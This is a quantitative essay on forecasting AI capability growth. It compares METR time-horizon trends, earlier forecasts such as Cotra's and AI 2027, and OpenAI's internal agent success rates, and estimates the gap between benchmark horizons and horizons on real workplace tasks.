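| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
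| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Adding the condition that the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May makes the last date later. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The first four methods depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up, employees' self-reports and Anthropic's index. None of them extrapolates a task horizon, so uncertainty about METR's longest tasks affects them little.

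If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies a contribution from AI of between 1.24 and 2.6. A forecast that uses only simulations matching 1.7 is too narrow unless the forecaster repeats it across that range. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

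*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on these updates, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It argues that forecasters should be less sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's index, and that small changes in acceleration can shift the forecast dates dramatically. The error budget supports the second point, because an error in the growth rate accumulates over the whole forecast.

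A horizon can also be one of many inputs to a larger calculation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. He assumes task lengths have a Pareto tail, meaning the share of tasks longer than H falls as a power of H. If that power were one half, each doubling of the horizon would cover 29% of the remaining tasks. He combines this distribution with the growth of horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks.

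Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It requires AI to take over tasks fast enough and to do its existing tasks with less and less compute. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs, including the horizon trend, would resolve 24%. For this question, better data on efficiency would be more useful than a more precise estimate of the horizon trend.

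### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra's January forecast is the clearest test of a horizon extrapolation. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours imply a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, narrower than the 1.16 in the error budget for a reported number. Growing from 5 hours in late November 2025 to her median by the end of 2026 takes 2.3 doublings in 13 months, or one about every 178 days, which is close to the slow long-run trend.

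At that rate, the best horizon would have been 6.6 hours when Opus 4.6 came out in February. METR's estimate of 12 hours was 0.9 doublings above the trend, but the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was below the trend. Several of the corrected estimates are near 8 hours, only 0.3 doublings above the trend. Most of the apparent miss could therefore have been measurement error. Cotra also had other reasons to revise her forecast. For example, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

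Later results suggest that her growth rate was too low. Her trend implies a horizon of 15 hours at the start of September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours, so the gap had grown to 1.4 doublings. The change from TH1.1 to TH2 could explain some of that gap, though probably not all of it. Even so, 40 hours only matches her 80th percentile for the end of the year, which is unremarkable for a single forecast. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours would require another 1.3 doublings by then.

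An earlier forecast has also underestimated growth so far. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called it unlikely that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Reaching that level from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes required a doubling about every 101 days. Reaching it from the roughly four-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, requires a doubling every 118 days, which is slower than the recent trend of about 110 days. The forecast could still prove correct, but only if growth slows or the four-hour estimate is too high.

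By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. That figure is an average across categories. Averaging individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. In July, with more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

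The horizon result depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central simulation from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Neither the AI trend nor METR's measurement caused that difference. A forecaster can avoid such a problem by publishing the predicted values and code along with the chart.

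Forecasts of other measures erred in both directions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software repairs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the result was 81%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, and the survey's respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two. A forecaster who checked only one of these measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the overall pace.

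### Telling a wrong trend from a wrong measurement

The uplift result in the grading of *AI 2027* shows how a measurement error can look like slow progress. Uplift, AI's contribution to software research, was behind the scenario mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Because the forecast started too high, its miss is weak evidence of how fast uplift had grown since then.

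How the miss changes over time helps to separate these errors. Measured in doublings, it stays the same if the starting level was wrong and grows in proportion to time if the growth rate was wrong. In Cotra's case, the time since Opus 4.5 came out was nearly four times as long in September as in February. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 8 hours, the miss grew about fivefold, which is roughly what a wrong growth rate would produce. If it was 12 hours, the miss grew by only about two-thirds, and the starting level or the February measurement was probably wrong as well.

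Retesting old models is a more direct check. If METR tests Opus 4.5 on TH2 and its measured horizon doubles, the horizons forecast from the old five-hour figure should also be doubled before anyone grades the forecast's growth rate. A forecaster can prepare for this by recording the starting level, the growth rate and the test separately. If the forecaster records only a prediction such as "24 hours by December", nobody can tell later which of the three caused an error.

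## Checking the forecast against real work

A forecast can be right about METR's next measurement and still be wrong about what AI models will do inside a company. Applying it to real work also requires the gap, which is the benchmark horizon divided by the horizon on that work. If the gap stays constant, the horizon on real work follows the same trend a fixed number of doublings later. If the gap widens, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, so the delay grows over time.

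Some gap is likely, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

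METR's original study offers some evidence that the gap is constant. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks by messiness, and as Todd recounts, AI models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, none of the tasks was as messy as original research, and a program had to be able to score them all, so the result supports a constant gap only for moderately messy software work.

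### Success rates inside OpenAI

In a November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents succeed unaided at the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both the successes and the human times are estimates. For an earlier version of the analysis, in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, and grouped them by the estimated time a human would take. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as well as data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate substantially. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 40, and have uncertain outcomes on 20, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%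 to 60%.

The September and November figures are not directly comparable. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. The November rates also count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, whereas in the September data people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A 30% success rate for tasks of that length would fall below 15% if only unaided successes counted. Treating the figures as one series could therefore make ability appear to fall when it had not.

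Converting the November data into horizons lets a forecaster compare them with METR's. The horizons in the table come from placing the tasks in each band at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and fitting a success curve to the two points. The table includes horizons calculated with a separate slope for each month and with a single slope of 0.58, the average of the two, which happens to equal the shared slope on METR's tasks.

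| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, single slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, single slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 50% horizons for October are fairly secure because they lie close to the data. The 80% horizons lie far outside the two bands, so they depend heavily on the slope. The same four success rates therefore fit both an 80% horizon that grew by a quarter in seven months and one that quadrupled.

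### Changes in what researchers hand over

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise in success may not be due to better models alone. A change in tasks could shift the overall rate because agents succeed much more often at some kinds of work than others. From August to October, they succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code to run finished models for users. Among broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

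Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and code for running models, and the success rate on each kind stays constant. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. That 11-point increase is almost half of the 23-point rise on tasks of two to four hours. The monitoring share would have to increase by 43 percentage points to explain the whole rise. A shift toward monitoring is plausible, since OpenAI said monitoring was among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

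Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start to the middle of 2026. OpenAI's own researchers are a different group, and dividing tasks into bands by length removes most of the effect of length, but tasks can still get longer within a band. If the typical task in the two-to-four-hour band went from 2.5 hours to 3.5, a slope of 0.58 implies that the success rate would fall by about seven percentage points.

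OpenAI could separate these effects by calculating the success rate for each kind of work every month and weighting the rates by each kind's share of the work in March. This would not correct for changes within each kind of work. For a stricter check, OpenAI could save a sample of the tasks from March, with the files and instructions the agents had then, and give them to the October model.

Even a fixed mix of tasks would cover only the work that researchers choose to delegate. If they delegate half the tasks in a band and agents would succeed at 10% of the rest, the 46% success rate on delegated tasks corresponds to 28% on all tasks in the band.

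Measures of how much researchers use agents cannot replace success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, after an elevenfold increase. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose 62% in a month to $2,400. According to EconoTimes, such a rise can reflect more expensive models or changes in how agents behave. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index has risen at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar, though the two indexes combine different benchmarks.

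### Naam's case for a large and growing gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these data contradict the forecasts. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail.

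For comparison, Naam uses the models' scores on capability indexes to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's test. These estimates are 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high, though he acknowledges that the forecasters had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

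These are two separate claims, and the evidence for a large gap is much better than the evidence for a growing one.

### How large the gap is

The inferred benchmark figures are one source of uncertainty. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 8.8 hours for the comparison with OpenAI and 6.2 hours for the one with Google. METR's longest measured 80% horizon is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours for both comparisons reduces the gaps to 15 and 27. These figures are cautious because four hours may well be too low for newer models, but they show that most of the gap doesn't come from the index.

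A larger part of the gap may arise because the two sides time different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own software these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam mentions that such a difference could be tenfold and replies that his gaps are larger. But a tenfold difference would leave gaps of only 3.3 and 4.1, or 1.5 and 2.7 with the four-hour figure.

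This correction applies only if OpenAI's and Google's time estimates are for their own experienced staff. If they are for a skilled outsider, the two scales already match and the full gap remains. Even if the correction is right, it changes only the unit of time, not what the models can do, so anyone estimating how many hours of an experienced researcher's work an agent can replace still has to apply the full gap.

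Ambiguous and unsolvable tasks shorten measured 80% horizons much more than 50% horizons. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.58, this shortens the measured 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.3.

Whether to remove broken or unclear tasks from the workplace data depends on the purpose of the forecast. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its test, so a comparison of models' abilities should exclude them here too. A forecast that helps a manager decide how much work to delegate should keep them, because the manager will have to deal with them anyway. A person can ask what an unclear request means, but an agent that does the same may get no credit if the success rate counts only unaided work.

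Comparing 50% horizons avoids much of this trouble, because it doesn't need an index and a few impossible tasks matter less at 50%. Recent models have a reported horizon of about a work week on TH2. If that means 40 hours, it is 16 to 18 times the October horizon of 2.2 to 2.5 hours calculated from OpenAI's data. The comparison still uses figures from different tasks and possibly different models. Measured in doublings, the reference group could account for anything from just over half of a 17-fold gap to all of it. If OpenAI's estimates represent its own staff, a typical tenfold difference would reduce the gap to less than twofold.

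The kind of work also matters about as much as the difference between test and workplace. Unaided success differs by 2.4 in log-odds between writing code to run models and monitoring training runs. On a curve with a slope of 0.58, that equals an 18-fold difference in task length. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which would explain some of the difference in success. Even so, a company cannot assume that one average gap applies to all its work.

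### Whether the gap is widening

Google's chart covers a single period, so it gives no evidence about growth. The argument for a widening gap depends on OpenAI's series, and Naam's comparison covers only June to October. With a doubling time of 110 days, METR's trend predicts about 1.1 doublings in that time. To detect a shortfall, a forecaster has to measure a roughly twofold change in an 80% horizon, and a small change in slope could produce an error that large.

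Over the longer period from March to October, the result depends on whether the fit uses separate slopes or a shared one. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon doubles every 19 months, which supports Naam, while the 50% horizon doubles every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for TH2. With a shared slope, both double every 3.5 months and the gap between them doesn't widen. METR's test results favour a shared slope, but nobody has shown that this holds for workplace tasks.

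Changes in delegation could make growth look too fast. If they accounted for half of the gain in log-odds, the single-slope doubling time would be seven months instead of 3.5, and the gap would be widening. The reference group could have the opposite effect over time. Newcomers spend part of each task learning the project, and that share probably shrinks as tasks get longer, so the difference between METR's contractors and experienced staff may matter less at longer horizons. A constant gap is a reasonable starting assumption, but a widening gap is a serious alternative.

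### Work that depends on judgement

The success rates are least informative about work that takes judgement and gives no quick feedback. An experiment plan can look sensible when an agent finishes it and prove worthless a month later. OpenAI's September analysis included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which tends to exclude this kind of work. METR's November update found models weaker at judgement than at coding.

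The other evidence from OpenAI is researchers' accounts. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some described the agents as lacking research taste and producing "AI slop" that needs close review. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

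These accounts suggest that agents have begun to contribute ideas in at least one area, but a handful of interviews cannot establish a success rate or a trend. On the separate question of usefulness, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the latest internal model than have a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer's help.

The researchers' accounts suggest that the gap is different for choosing research directions than for OpenAI's delegated tasks. A forecast for research as a whole therefore needs separate estimates for tasks with checkable results and for tasks that depend on judgement.

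### Applying the correction

If the time horizon on real work is always 30 times shorter than on the benchmark, it reaches any given length log2(30), or about 4.9, doubling times later. That delay is about 14 months if the doubling time is 89 days, 18 months if it is 110 days and 32 months if it is 196 days.

If the gap widens at a steady exponential rate, the forecaster has to subtract its growth from the benchmark's:

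1/(doubling time on real work) = 1/(benchmark doubling time) − 1/(doubling time of the gap)

If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the gap doubles every 13 months, the horizon on real work doubles every five months. The table starts from a 40-hour benchmark horizon in September 2026 and gives the date when the 50% horizon on real work reaches a month of work (167 hours).

| Gap | Doubling time on real work | Date of a one-month horizon |
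|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
| Constant at 4 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Constant at 30 | 3.6 months | October 2028 |
| 30 at first, doubling every 13 months | 5 months | July 2029 |
| 30 at first, doubling every 7.4 months | 7 months | September 2030 |

The doubling times of five and seven months match two of the readings of OpenAI's data, the 50% horizon with separate slopes and the single-slope estimate with half the gain removed. A doubling time of 19 months would push the date to 2037. A forecaster who takes the starting horizon and the doubling time directly from workplace data should not also apply a gap, because those figures already include it.

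Uncertainty about the size of the gap also adds to the forecast's error. A forecaster who doesn't know whose working time the company data represent might give the gap an 80% range from 3 to 30. That is a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings, larger than the 1.03 for the benchmark horizon a year ahead. If the errors are independent, the total standard deviation is 1.66 doublings. Halving the error in the starting horizon would reduce the total only to 1.59, so measuring the gap is a better use of money for a forecast about work.

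A company can check the forecast against its own tasks. It would choose the tasks before seeing any results, record how long its experienced staff need for each, and have reviewers grade the output without knowing which model produced it. With 60 unrelated tasks near the horizon and one run each, the standard error of the success rate is about 6.5 percentage points, or 0.45 doublings at a logistic slope of 0.58 per doubling. That is precise enough to distinguish a threefold gap from a thirtyfold gap, which are 3.3 doublings apart.

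Detecting a change in the gap takes longer. If the gap doubles every 13 months, real work falls behind the benchmark by less than half a doubling in six months, which is about the standard error of a single test. After two years it would have fallen behind by 1.8 doublings, and the company could detect that by repeating the test if it had kept the original tasks and ran the newer models on them.
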